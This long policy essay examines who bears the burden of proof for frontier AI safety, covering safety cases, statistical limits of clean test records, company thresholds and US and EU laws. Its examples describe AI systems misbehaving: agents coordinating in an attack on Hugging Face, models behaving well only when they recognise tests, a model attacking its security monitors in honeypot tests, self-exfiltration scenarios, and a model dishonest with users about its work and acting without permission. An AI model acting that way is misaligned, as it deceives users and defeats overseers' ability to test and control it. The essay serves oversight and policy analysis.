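The usual proposal is that an AI developer that accepts the burden of proof should submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. The paper also says engineers should keep each safety case up to date from the start of development until the system is retired. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues worked out what a safety case for advanced AI might contain.

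A developer writing a safety case chooses the argument and the evidence, whereas a drug company follows a set sequence of trials. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) treats this flexibility as a strength, because developers can use whatever methods suit a particular system. A regulator also doesn't have to predict which tests next year's models will need. The drawback is that the regulator must judge an argument made by the company that wants permission.

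### Building the case

Suppose a company wants to sell an AI agent that does office work online. Under the framework that Clymer and colleagues propose, it would take these steps:

1. Describe the system and its setting. The system includes the model, the software around it and the staff who review suspicious activity. The setting includes who can use the agent, what it can reach and how long the permission lasts.
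2. Specify the unacceptable outcomes. "The agent won't cause a catastrophe" is too vague to test, so the company replaces it with narrower claims, such as "nobody will use the agent to build a biological weapon" and "the model's weights won't leave our servers."
3. Justify its assumptions about the setting, for example that customers with permission to retrain the model will obey the terms of service.
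4. Divide the system into parts small enough to analyze.
5. Give evidence that each part, acting alone, is very unlikely to cause any of the outcomes.
6. Do the same for the parts acting together. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had found a way to communicate, so an assessment of one agent at a time would have missed much of the danger.

The top claim needs a limit on risk. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe during the period of use. They use "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, which is far milder than extinction, and they want stricter limits for worse outcomes. The risks of separate outcomes add up. If the company shows that each of five outcomes has a 0.05 percent chance, the total is about 0.25 percent, which is over the limit.

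Each claim also needs a search for defeaters, which are facts that would undermine it if true. For instance, the claim about the terms of service fails if a criminal can open an account under a false name. A developer is badly placed to do this search alone. *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases* warns that asking people to argue that a system is safe may encourage them to reason toward the answer they want.

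In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, even though it had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the review of the accident, proposed changing safety cases into "risk cases" so that reviewers would concentrate on how a system might fail. Clymer and colleagues propose using both, with outside experts writing the risk case. The two sides would argue before the regulator, as if the AI system were on trial. The experts would need some evidence for each danger they raised, like the citizens' groups at Oyster Creek, but the developer would still have the burden of persuasion.

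An oversight can matter more than any of the numbers in the case. If there is a 5 percent chance that the developer has missed something that would make the risk 4 percent, that alone adds 0.2 percentage points to the risk, which is twice the limit.

### Four kinds of argument

Clymer and colleagues sort the possible arguments into four kinds, which they illustrate with a robber who might steal a diamond:

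- Inability: the system couldn't cause the outcome in any realistic setting, even without restrictions. The robber is an infant.
- Control: monitoring, isolation and other restrictions would stop the system, as a jail stops a robber.
- Trustworthiness: the system could cause the outcome but reliably behaves as its developer intends. The robber doesn't steal.
- Deference: AI advisers that judge safety at least as well as human experts say that the system is safe. The head of the security company says that the diamond is secure.

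They expect developers to move down this list as AI becomes more powerful. Inability arguments are practical now and can be strong, but they will stop working for very useful systems. An AI system that could do half of all cognitive work, measured by its economic value, could probably also support itself and copy itself on the internet.

A trustworthiness argument has to cover untested situations, and Clymer and colleagues think that making one for advanced systems will probably require fundamental research advances. Deferring to AI advisers doesn't avoid this problem, because somebody must first show that the advisers are trustworthy.

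### An inability argument from start to finish

Suppose the company wants to show that its office agent couldn't escape, earn money and keep itself running. Clymer and colleagues outline how such an argument works. The test results in this example are invented.

1. The threat is that the agent copies itself to outside computers and makes enough money to keep spreading.
2. A red team, whose job is to find ways of causing harm, works out a strategy. The agent would open online accounts, do paid work and rent computers.
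3. The red team chooses a proxy task, something safe to test that the agent would have to be able to do to carry out the strategy. Here the task is to open an account on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs.
4. Testers do the task themselves and train the agent on their demonstrations, in case it has an ability that ordinary prompting wouldn't reveal.
5. The agent fails all 100 attempts.
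6. The company concludes that the agent can't open accounts, so it can't earn money, so it can't sustain itself.

The test supports this conclusion only if the threat requires the proxy task. Success at the task wouldn't show that the agent was dangerous, since opening an account is a small part of surviving on the internet. Testers should therefore include easy tasks. If the agent fails even those, it would have to improve a lot before it became dangerous, which gives the company a margin of safety. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) uses the same chain of reasoning for hacking, from a model of the risk to proxy tasks, test conditions and results.

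The argument can fail at step 4. More careful prompting sometimes improves a model's performance a great deal, so a weak attempt to bring out an ability may miss it. Training the model on demonstrations is better, but it can also miss an ability if there are too few demonstrations or if the model would succeed by a method the testers didn't use. Clymer and colleagues say researchers don't yet understand well when this training is reliable. Proving that a model has an ability is much easier than proving that it lacks one, because one success is enough.

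Steps 2 and 3 are also weak if the agent has another way to reach the same result. An agent that can't open an account might steal money or break into other people's computers, as some agents did in 2026. The company would need another proxy task for hacking. No red team will think of everything, so the company must show that its team is about as inventive as the people and AI systems that might try to cause harm.

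Developers sometimes miss important problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) discloses that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports a similar concern from Anthropic researchers, who argued in November 2026 that single-prompt tests may not show how a model behaves as a conversation develops.

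A model that recognizes tests is a problem for both inability and trustworthiness arguments, because it might hide an ability or behave well only during tests. Suppose an agent would misbehave in 2 percent of real tasks. If it couldn't tell tests from real tasks, 500 tests would almost certainly expose it. If it recognized 90 percent of tests and behaved well in those, it would misbehave in only 0.2 percent of tests and have a 37 percent chance of passing all 500. If it recognized every test, no number of tests would be enough. OpenAI now recommends that developers track whether models recognize tests and set thresholds for blocking them, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

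Even if the conclusion is right on the day of release, it may not stay right. Users may find better scaffolding (the software that helps a model plan and use tools), or the agent may learn from its work. The company can retest the agent and withdraw it if necessary, unless it has published the weights. If it has published them, its argument has to hold for every version that other people might make.

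### How little a clean record proves

The 100 failed attempts at step 5 prove less than they seem to. If an event has probability *p* in each trial, the chance that it never happens in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that a clean record can't rule out with 95 percent confidence, set this chance to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The approximation is good except when *n* is very small.

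| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 260,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the trials alone can't establish that. In the example, 100 failed attempts are compatible with a 3 percent chance of success per attempt. At that rate, if 100 copies of the agent each tried once, there would be a 95 percent chance that at least one would succeed.

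The top claim is even harder to prove by counting trials. If customers use the agent a million times and any failure would be a catastrophe, a 0.1 percent limit on the risk for the whole period means a failure rate of about one in a billion per use. Showing that would take 3 billion trials without a failure. A developer therefore has to explain why the failure wouldn't happen and use tests to check the explanation.

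The formula also assumes that the trials resemble real use and are independent of one another. A thousand slight variations on one prompt may provide little more evidence than a single trial. Clymer worries about problems that, like a drug's rare side effects, appear in use but not in tests. If a model turned hostile once in 100,000 tasks, 10,000 tests would probably miss it, but it would happen about ten times a day if the model did a million tasks daily.

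OpenAI reported a clean record of this type in September 2026 for its model GPT-6 Astra. The company made "honeypot" tests from the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, the hacking challenges behind the July break-in. In these tests, a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of tests and Astra never did. OpenAI did not give the number of tests with this result. If there were 50, Astra's true rate of attempts could still be about 6 percent, and if there were 1,000, about 0.3 percent. Astra is clearly better than its predecessor on these tests either way, but a regulator would need the number to know how much better.

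Astra also refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cyber "jailbreak" tests, which use tricks to get forbidden help from a model. But a refusal rate alone can't support a claim of safety, because an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt independently had an 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59 percent chance of getting past the refusals at least once. This isn't the chance of a successful attack, because OpenAI has other safeguards behind the refusals.

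### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

OpenAI ran these tests under a policy it wrote itself. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve such policies from AI companies. Most work like a very short safety case, in which the company names some dangerous abilities in advance and says what it will do if a model has them.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two capability thresholds: a model that reaches "High" could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one that reaches "Critical" could open new ones. Under the *Preparedness Framework* itself, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches High until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, that requirement also applies during development.

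Read literally, the requirement for Critical models begins when a model reaches the threshold, so somebody would have to show that it had. OpenAI reversed that burden for Astra by treating doubt as a reason to restrict the model. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, which OpenAI published on August 7, 2026, says the company "cannot rule out" that Astra has Critical hacking ability. A model can qualify as Critical by, for example, finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI hadn't finished its tests, but it paused all internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

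By September 1 OpenAI had decided that Astra met the threshold, partly because the model had turned previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system into working attacks. OpenAI could no longer make an inability argument, so its case for release had to depend on Astra's behavior and on safeguards. It concluded that these were good enough and planned to limit the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers at first.

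"Sufficiently minimized" is a matter of judgment, like the NRC's "reasonable assurance", but OpenAI makes the judgment about its own product, so the company that has the burden of persuasion also decides whether it has met it. A group of OpenAI's leaders recommends safeguards, top management approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

Anthropic found in September 2026 that its model Opus 5.5 had not crossed its higher threshold for weapons. That finding amounts to an inability argument, so anyone judging it should look for weak elicitation, missing threats and the other faults described above. They should also ask what Anthropic would have done if the evidence had been unclear. If Anthropic would still have treated the model as below the threshold, doubt would have counted in the model's favor, the reverse of what OpenAI did with Astra in August.

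A company can also change what happens when it fails to meet its burden of proof. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new policy the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor, so failing to show that its safeguards were adequate was not enough on its own to make it stop.

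One reasonable argument for the change is that the public may be no safer if a careful company stops and a careless one carries on. But a rival's progress isn't evidence that Anthropic's model is safe. If Anthropic goes ahead for this reason, it should say that it hasn't met the burden of proof and defend the decision on other grounds. Anthropic isn't alone in making its standards depend on competitors. OpenAI's 2025 update also discusses how OpenAI might respond if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

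Later in September, OpenAI canceled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the results of its own tests. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, recounts that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that the model had regressed in two ways. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

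The decision shows that a company's tests can stop a release, but OpenAI may not have given up much. Astra was less than a month old, and the company hoped to train new models from the same base. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, because the model wouldn't have been good for users. The policy would face a harder test if customers loved a model that the safety team couldn't vouch for.

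### Safety cases before training continues

A safety case written just before launch would have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for developers to be required to produce safety documentation, ideally amounting to a safety case, before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks.)

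The guidelines cover training the model to behave as intended, containing it, and monitoring it. Under the guidelines, developers should keep tamper-proof records of what agents do and have a system that automatically pauses a run when it detects a serious problem. The Indian Express also reports a recommendation that automated graders shouldn't see a model's step-by-step reasoning. If graders rewarded reasoning that looked harmless, the model could learn to write it, and the people monitoring the model would lose one of their best sources of evidence.

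These guidelines don't cover deployment. In November, however, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a wider process, in which a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and again before public release. The company said it had introduced safety cases and that it believed frontier training should take place without live internet access.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that on December 1, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that every company show it has adequate safeguards each time its models are about to pass a set level of capability. They did not specify who would enforce this.

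They would base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that companies' perplexity figures are hard to compare and that the measure misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more dangerous while its score hardly changed, so perplexity alone would be a poor trigger.

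Altman and Brockman also argue that even a system fully aligned with human intentions could escape human control if its abilities went too far beyond what people can understand. That would create a problem for safety cases too, because evidence that nobody understands can't persuade a regulator. Clymer and colleagues propose that AI advisers eventually assess such evidence, but people would still need a way to decide whether to believe the advisers.

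### When nobody can write the case

Critics can object that people who demand safety cases are asking for something that doesn't exist. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. *Toward Safety Cases for AI Scheming* sketches how a developer might argue that a system won't cause a catastrophe by secretly pursuing its own goals, but acknowledges that the sketch lacks details crucial to a strong case.

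In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026) doubts that the methods of safety engineering transfer to advanced AI at all. Engineers begin by defining the system's boundary, and they usually assess only its intended use in stated conditions. But an agent's boundary is hard to define if it can write its own tools and recruit other agents, and some of the worst dangers come from unintended use.

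The reply is that immature science is a reason not to proceed, just as a drug company can't sell a medicine on the grounds that nobody knows how to test it. If the science can't yet show that a system is safe, it can't justify confidence that the system is safe, and a developer who proceeds is asking the public to bear the risk.

This reply would be unfair if no system could meet the demand, but some can. AISI once held that capability tests were enough for the models of the time, because those models couldn't cause an irreversible loss of control. Developers can still make inability arguments for weaker models and for particular dangers. The demand is hard to meet mainly for the most capable systems, which people also have the most reason to worry about.

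The objection is stronger against a rule that would stop research as well as release. Developers learn some of what they need for a safety case by building and testing models, as OpenAI did when limited internal use revealed failures that its earlier tests had missed. A regulator could leave room for this by requiring less proof before an experiment than before a release, though after July 2026 it shouldn't assume that an experiment is isolated. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AISI, 2026) observes that progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk, and that risks now appear earlier, during development.

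A developer that can't justify a general release may still be able to justify a smaller request, such as a one-month trial with 100 users and no internet access. If it can't justify that either, it may argue that the benefits are worth the risk, or that a less careful rival will go first. Those are arguments for letting it proceed without proof of safety, and whoever decides should judge them as such.

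## Assigning the duty to produce evidence when the developer holds it

Where no law requires a safety case, critics who want a model restricted have to show that it is dangerous. The developer holds most of the evidence they would need, including the model's weights, training records, internal test results and incident logs. Courts often face disputes in which one side has to prove facts that the other side holds, and they sometimes move the burden of proof to the side that holds them.

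### The rule about special knowledge

In *United States v. Denver & Rio Grande Railroad* (1903), the federal government sued over timber that a railway's workers had cut on public land. The railway could lawfully take such timber to build or repair its line. The U.S. Supreme Court said it would be difficult, perhaps impossible, for the government to show that the timber was for another purpose, while the railway could easily show what it was for. The railway therefore had to prove that the timber was for building or repairing its line. Carolina Academic Press' *Allocation of Burdens* (2018), part of a textbook on evidence, lists three grounds for assigning a burden, which are possession of the evidence, policy and probabilities.

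The rule has limits, and they decided *Schaffer v. Weast*, the dispute over school fees. The parents argued that the county knew far more than they did about what its schools could offer. The U.S. Supreme Court called this their most plausible argument but replied that the rule is "far from being universal". Congress had already addressed this gap in knowledge by giving parents the right to read all the school's records on their child, obtain an independent evaluation at public expense if they disagreed with the school's, and recover their lawyers' fees if they won. Given those rights, the Court saw no need to move the burden of persuasion.

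Someone who suspects that an AI model is dangerous usually has no comparable rights. Legislators could follow the Court's reasoning by giving outsiders access to the evidence while leaving them the burden of persuasion. Alternatively, they could let developers keep the evidence private but require them to prove safety. Letting developers keep the evidence private while still requiring critics to prove danger is the hardest arrangement to defend.

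Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting, thought the burden also affects how the party bearing it behaves. She pointed out that the county offered the boy a suitable place only after a lower court had put the burden on the county. He was also starting high school by then, so the timing isn't conclusive. An AI developer that expected to have to prove its case might likewise test more carefully from the start.

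### What outsiders cannot find out

Anyone can test a public model by typing prompts into it, and outsiders have found many flaws that way. But they can't see how the model behaved during training, what it does without its safeguards, or what an unreleased model can do. Even METR, which OpenAI invited to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, couldn't run the main model involved.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, give an earlier example. In 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the decisions that led to it, so other researchers couldn't learn from them.

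Developers don't hold all the relevant facts. Intelligence agencies know more about which terrorists want a biological weapon, and hospitals know more about how they would cope with an attack. So the rule about special knowledge supports making a developer produce evidence about its model, but not about everything else that would have to happen for the model to cause a catastrophe.

### When the developer doesn't know either

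Unlike the railway, which knew why its workers had cut the trees, a developer may not know whether its model could help an amateur make a virus. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, states that new abilities sometimes emerge unpredictably and that the inner workings of models remain poorly understood. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

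In such cases a developer is better able than others to find out. It can retrain the model, switch off the safeguards, search the training data and delay the release while it does so. That justifies a duty to investigate as well as to disclose what it already knows. If a thorough investigation settles nothing, the developer has still met its burden of production. The decision then depends on who has the burden of persuasion, which can't be assigned based on special access to the facts because nobody has them.

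If a company must disclose only the dangers it knows about, it has a financial reason not to look for them. Suppose a test costs $1 million and has a 10 percent chance of revealing a danger that would cost the company $50 million in delays. Running the test costs $6 million on average, and skipping it costs nothing unless the danger later does harm. Casper and colleagues quote published legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a design flaw may help the other side in a lawsuit. They conclude that companies will tend to avoid writing dangers down unless the law requires documentation.

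### Governor Newsom's veto

The dispute over waiting for evidence became prominent in September 2024, when California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to be able to shut down models under their control and to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm. The bill would also have required outside audits and incident reports, protected whistleblowers, and barred the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm.

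Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave these grounds:

- The bill covered models because of their cost and size. Smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the public could get a "false sense of security".
- It ignored how people would use a model. A large system would have faced strict standards even for basic functions, whether or not it made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.
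- It might hold back innovation that benefits the public.
- It wasn't informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do and where they are heading. A California law might be needed, he wrote, but it had to rest on "empirical evidence and science".

In much of his veto message, Newsom disagreed with the skeptics, although some people cite the veto as a victory for them. He agreed that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. At that point, he wanted the government to regulate specific, known risks, as more than a dozen bills he had just signed did, while state and federal agencies studied the others.

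Governor Newsom didn't say how much evidence would be enough, or how agencies would get it from companies that had no duty to provide it. His objections were stronger against the bar on dangerous releases than against the audits and incident reports, which would have produced some of the evidence he found missing, but the veto blocked all three. California State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied in a press release that companies' voluntary commitments "are not enforceable" and rejected any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis.

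Newsom asked the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and other experts to help with the missing analysis, as Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported. Their response, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), came out the following June. It treated gaps in the evidence as a reason to require transparency, give outside researchers access and set up a system for reporting harmful incidents. It added that evidence need not come from harm that has already happened, since people can predict what a nuclear weapon would do without seeing one explode. Newsom signed a disclosure law that autumn.

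### Whether to wait for evidence

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell wrote their paper between the veto and the California report. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The existing evidence about AI is biased. Companies choose what to disclose, some harms are hard to measure, unprecedented harms leave no data, and much of the research comes from people whom the industry employs or funds.
2. If a government acts only on strong existing evidence, it will therefore neglect some risks systematically.
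3. Rules differ in what they need to justify them. Substantive rules limit what developers may do, as a ban on a food ingredient does. Process rules govern how they do it, as a requirement for a nutrition label does.
4. Limited understanding can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule. It is a reason to pass a process rule, because process rules produce information.

"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" proposes that governments act immediately on 15 measures that produce evidence. These include registering frontier models, funding public institutes to study risks, and requiring internal and independent risk assessments, security documentation and incident reports. By its count, none of the seven jurisdictions it examined fully required independent assessments in February 2025.

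They also warn that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation for decades. That history is a good reason to ask who benefits from a delay, but it doesn't show that the people asking for evidence about AI are wrong. Tobacco companies were denying a harm that had already made people ill, whereas the worst predicted harms from AI haven't happened.

Casper and colleagues criticize, among other work, a 2024 article by the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, who wrote that the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy". The article proposed four milestones: a classification of risks, research on how much AI adds to each risk beyond existing technology, a classification of possible policies, and a plan matching policies to circumstances. Casper and colleagues call these easy to agree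 with but "unworkably vague". They also complain that five of the authors had industry ties that the article didn't disclose.

In July 2025 Bommasani and 19 co-authors published a successor, *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, in the journal *Science*. They argued that evidence should inform policy and that policy should speed up the production of evidence. They recommended that governments encourage testing before release, require more disclosure about safety practices, monitor harm after release and protect outside researchers who test models in good faith. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell recommend similar measures. One of the co-authors was Arvind Narayanan, who opposes restricting AI on the basis of disputed forecasts, so a person can reject the forecasts and still want developers to produce evidence. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much evidence a government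 needs before it imposes more burdensome measures.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Their own review shows this delay. It came out in February 2026 and drew on evidence published before December 2025, so it doesn't cover the break-ins of July 2026.

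They describe practices that could improve the evidence, such as testing for dangerous abilities and reporting incidents. They make no policy recommendations, so neither side can cite them as support for governments acting now or waiting.

The dilemma between acting on limited evidence and waiting for more is real for a measure that is expensive and hard to reverse, such as a long ban. It is much milder for a duty to report incidents, which a legislature can repeal if the reports are useless. Waiting also doesn't produce evidence by itself. If developers don't have to run tests or share results, a legislature may know little more after two years than it did at the start, and the models it was worried about will be obsolete.

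The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), described two kinds of system that might reduce the dilemma. Some trigger particular safeguards when new evidence of risk appears, while others require developers to provide evidence of safety before a release. If nobody tests a model, the first kind lets the release go ahead without those safeguards, while the second prevents it.

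### Producing evidence without having to persuade

Four duties fall between leaving developers alone and making them prove that their models are safe.

| Duty | What it makes available | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Safety plans, test results and basic facts about the model | The company publishes generalities or only its good results |
| Incident reports | Failures during training, testing or use | Nobody notices the failure, or the company calls it minor |
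| Outside evaluators | Findings from people who don't work for the developer | The company limits their time, their access or what they may publish |
| Protection for whistleblowers | What employees know and the company hasn't reported | Employees don't know, or don't trust the protection |

The first three give the developer a burden of production but not a burden of persuasion. Whistleblower protection doesn't require the developer to produce evidence, but stops it from punishing employees who do. A developer can report alarming results and release the model anyway, unless some other rule forbids it. Whoever wants to stop the release still has to persuade a regulator, a court or a legislature, but can now use the developer's evidence to do so.

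The state agency in *Burdine* had a similar duty to give a reason for dismissing an employee, without having to prove that the reason was true. It would have lost if it had said nothing, whereas a company that ignores a disclosure rule may only have to pay a fine, which could cost less than revealing a dangerous flaw. A legislature could fix this by having the regulator presume that a model has a dangerous ability if its developer fails to run or report a required test for it. The presumption would hold until the developer showed otherwise. It should cover only tests that the developer could reasonably have run, or the developer would face another devil's proof.

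In September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress to require companies to report incidents and to give prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. These rules would require a company only to produce information. OpenAI also asked for mandatory "gates" before deployment, at which evaluators would check whether a model behaves as intended. The gates could amount to a burden of persuasion, but only if someone other than the developer decides whether the model has passed.

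### Secrecy, expense and self-chosen tests

Disclosure can reveal trade secrets, and a detailed account of a model's safeguards could help someone defeat them. Casper and colleagues would give the authorities the full documents and the public a redacted version. Redaction is sensible for security, but companies may also use it to hide what embarrasses them, so the regulator should have the final say on what the public sees.

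Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue that paperwork costs much less than a ban and that leading developers have already promised to do much of it. The cost matters more to small companies. If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is 0.5 percent of a $1 billion budget but half of a $10 million one. The usual solution is to cover only models above some threshold of cost or computing power, an approach Newsom objected to. They answer that a badly drawn threshold does little damage when the rule only requires a company to register its model, because the worst result is some unnecessary forms. Their answer is weaker for independent assessments, which take time and skilled staff, and it doesn't address a small but dangerous model that falls below the threshold.

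The most serious problem is that the company being tested often chooses the tests. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability, and each of ten independent tests has an 80 percent chance of detecting it. If the company runs one test and reports the result, the model has a 20 percent chance of looking safe. If the company runs all ten and chooses which to report, it has an 89 percent chance of getting at least one clean result, which it could publish without saying anything false.

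Developers could register their tests in advance and report every result, as drug companies must for most clinical trials. That would prevent them from hiding bad results, but not from choosing easy tests. Outside evaluators should therefore choose some of the tests and have enough access to the model to run them properly.

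## Comparing who must prove what in current laws and bills

The European and American laws that already cover frontier models require developers to disclose what they have done about catastrophic risk, but none requires them to convince a regulator that a model is safe before releasing it. Several bills in the U.S. Congress would go further, and they differ on who must prove what.

All the American bills were still drafts or in committee at the start of December 2026. For these bills and the existing laws, the table sets out who must show what, to whom and how convincingly, and what happens if they don't.

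| Rule | Who must show something | What they must show | To whom, and to what standard | If they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice (in force) | Developer | That it has assessed and reduced the model's systemic risks | European Commission; the code asks for a justification that the risks are acceptable | The model can go on sale, but the Commission can fine the developer or seek restrictions |
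| California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 (enacted) | Developer | What it has done about catastrophic risk, and any serious incidents | State officials and the public; no test of whether the model is safe enough | The state can seek penalties, but the release goes ahead |
| FRONTIER Act (House bill), emergency orders | Commerce Department | That a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk | The department itself, at a hearing; "adequate evidence" | The order lapses within 45 days |
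| AEGIS Act (Anthropic's draft) | Commerce Department | That a model poses a foreseeable and imminent danger | A federal judge; probably the ordinary civil standard | The model stays available |
| Duty-of-care bill (Senate draft) | Government | That a model is unsafe | Still under negotiation; the company could challenge a decision in court | The release goes ahead |
| American AI Security Act (House bill) | Developer, then the National Security Agency (NSA) | Developer: the model, its tests and its release plans. NSA: which safeguards it recommends | Each other; the Commerce Department would write the detailed rules | If the NSA misses its deadline, the developer may release the model |
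| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (House and Senate bills) | Developer | That its plans and its finished model satisfy new federal rules | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence, which would set the standard | The model stays unreleased |
| SAFE AI Act (House outline) | Developer for disclosure, government for an emergency stop | Developer: its safety framework and incidents. Government: a serious and immediate danger | Sponsors are still writing the text | No emergency stop |

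California's law, the FRONTIER Act and the AEGIS draft all set their threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. That is far below human extinction, so a government lawyer could use these rules without proving anything about extinction risk.

### Disclosure without approval

Of the laws in force, the EU AI Act comes closest to putting the burden of persuasion on the developer. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is powerful enough to create systemic risks. The developer can try to rebut the presumption with "sufficiently substantiated arguments". If the Commission rejects them, the developer must test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents.

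The code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to do this. A developer that signs it sends the Commission a report on each such model, explaining in detail why the risks are acceptable and under what conditions that justification would no longer hold. This is close to a safety case, but the developer makes the judgment itself and can sell the model without waiting for the Commission to agree. The Commission can ask it afterward to restrict or withdraw the model, and can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but a company that doesn't sign must show that it complies in some other adequate way.

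Governor Newsom signed SB 53, California's disclosure law, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and mostly follows California's law, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The version that New York's legislature first passed would also have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but lawmakers removed that ban before the law was final. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act describes Illinois's SB 315 as closely related to the California and New York laws.

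Under SB 53, a developer could report that it couldn't rule out that its model helps people make biological weapons, and release the model the same day. The release would break the law only if the developer's own framework said it wouldn't release such a model. The law requires the developer to keep the commitments in its framework, but lets it choose what they are. The developer can also change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

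### Outside verifiers and the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. The House referred it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill would extend disclosure duties like California's nationwide and add outside verification for the largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years.

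Each of these developers would have to hire a verification organization licensed by the Commerce Department. At least every six months, the verifier would judge whether, with the developer's safeguards in place, the anticipated benefits of its models outweighed their catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

That standard could permit a lot of risk. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of contributing to a million deaths. At $10 million per life, the expected loss is $100 billion, so the model would pass if its anticipated benefits were worth more than that. Drug law also weighs benefits against risks, but the patients who bear the risks are mostly the ones who stand to benefit.

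A developer that failed the test would have to tell the verifier how it planned to fix the problem, but it wouldn't automatically have to stop. The government would receive the verifier's opinion of the plan. The FRONTIER Act sets fines for refusing to hire a verifier or to give it access, but not for ignoring its advice. The department could still require corrective action by regulation. So the developer has a burden of production, and the main penalty for an unconvincing case is publicity.

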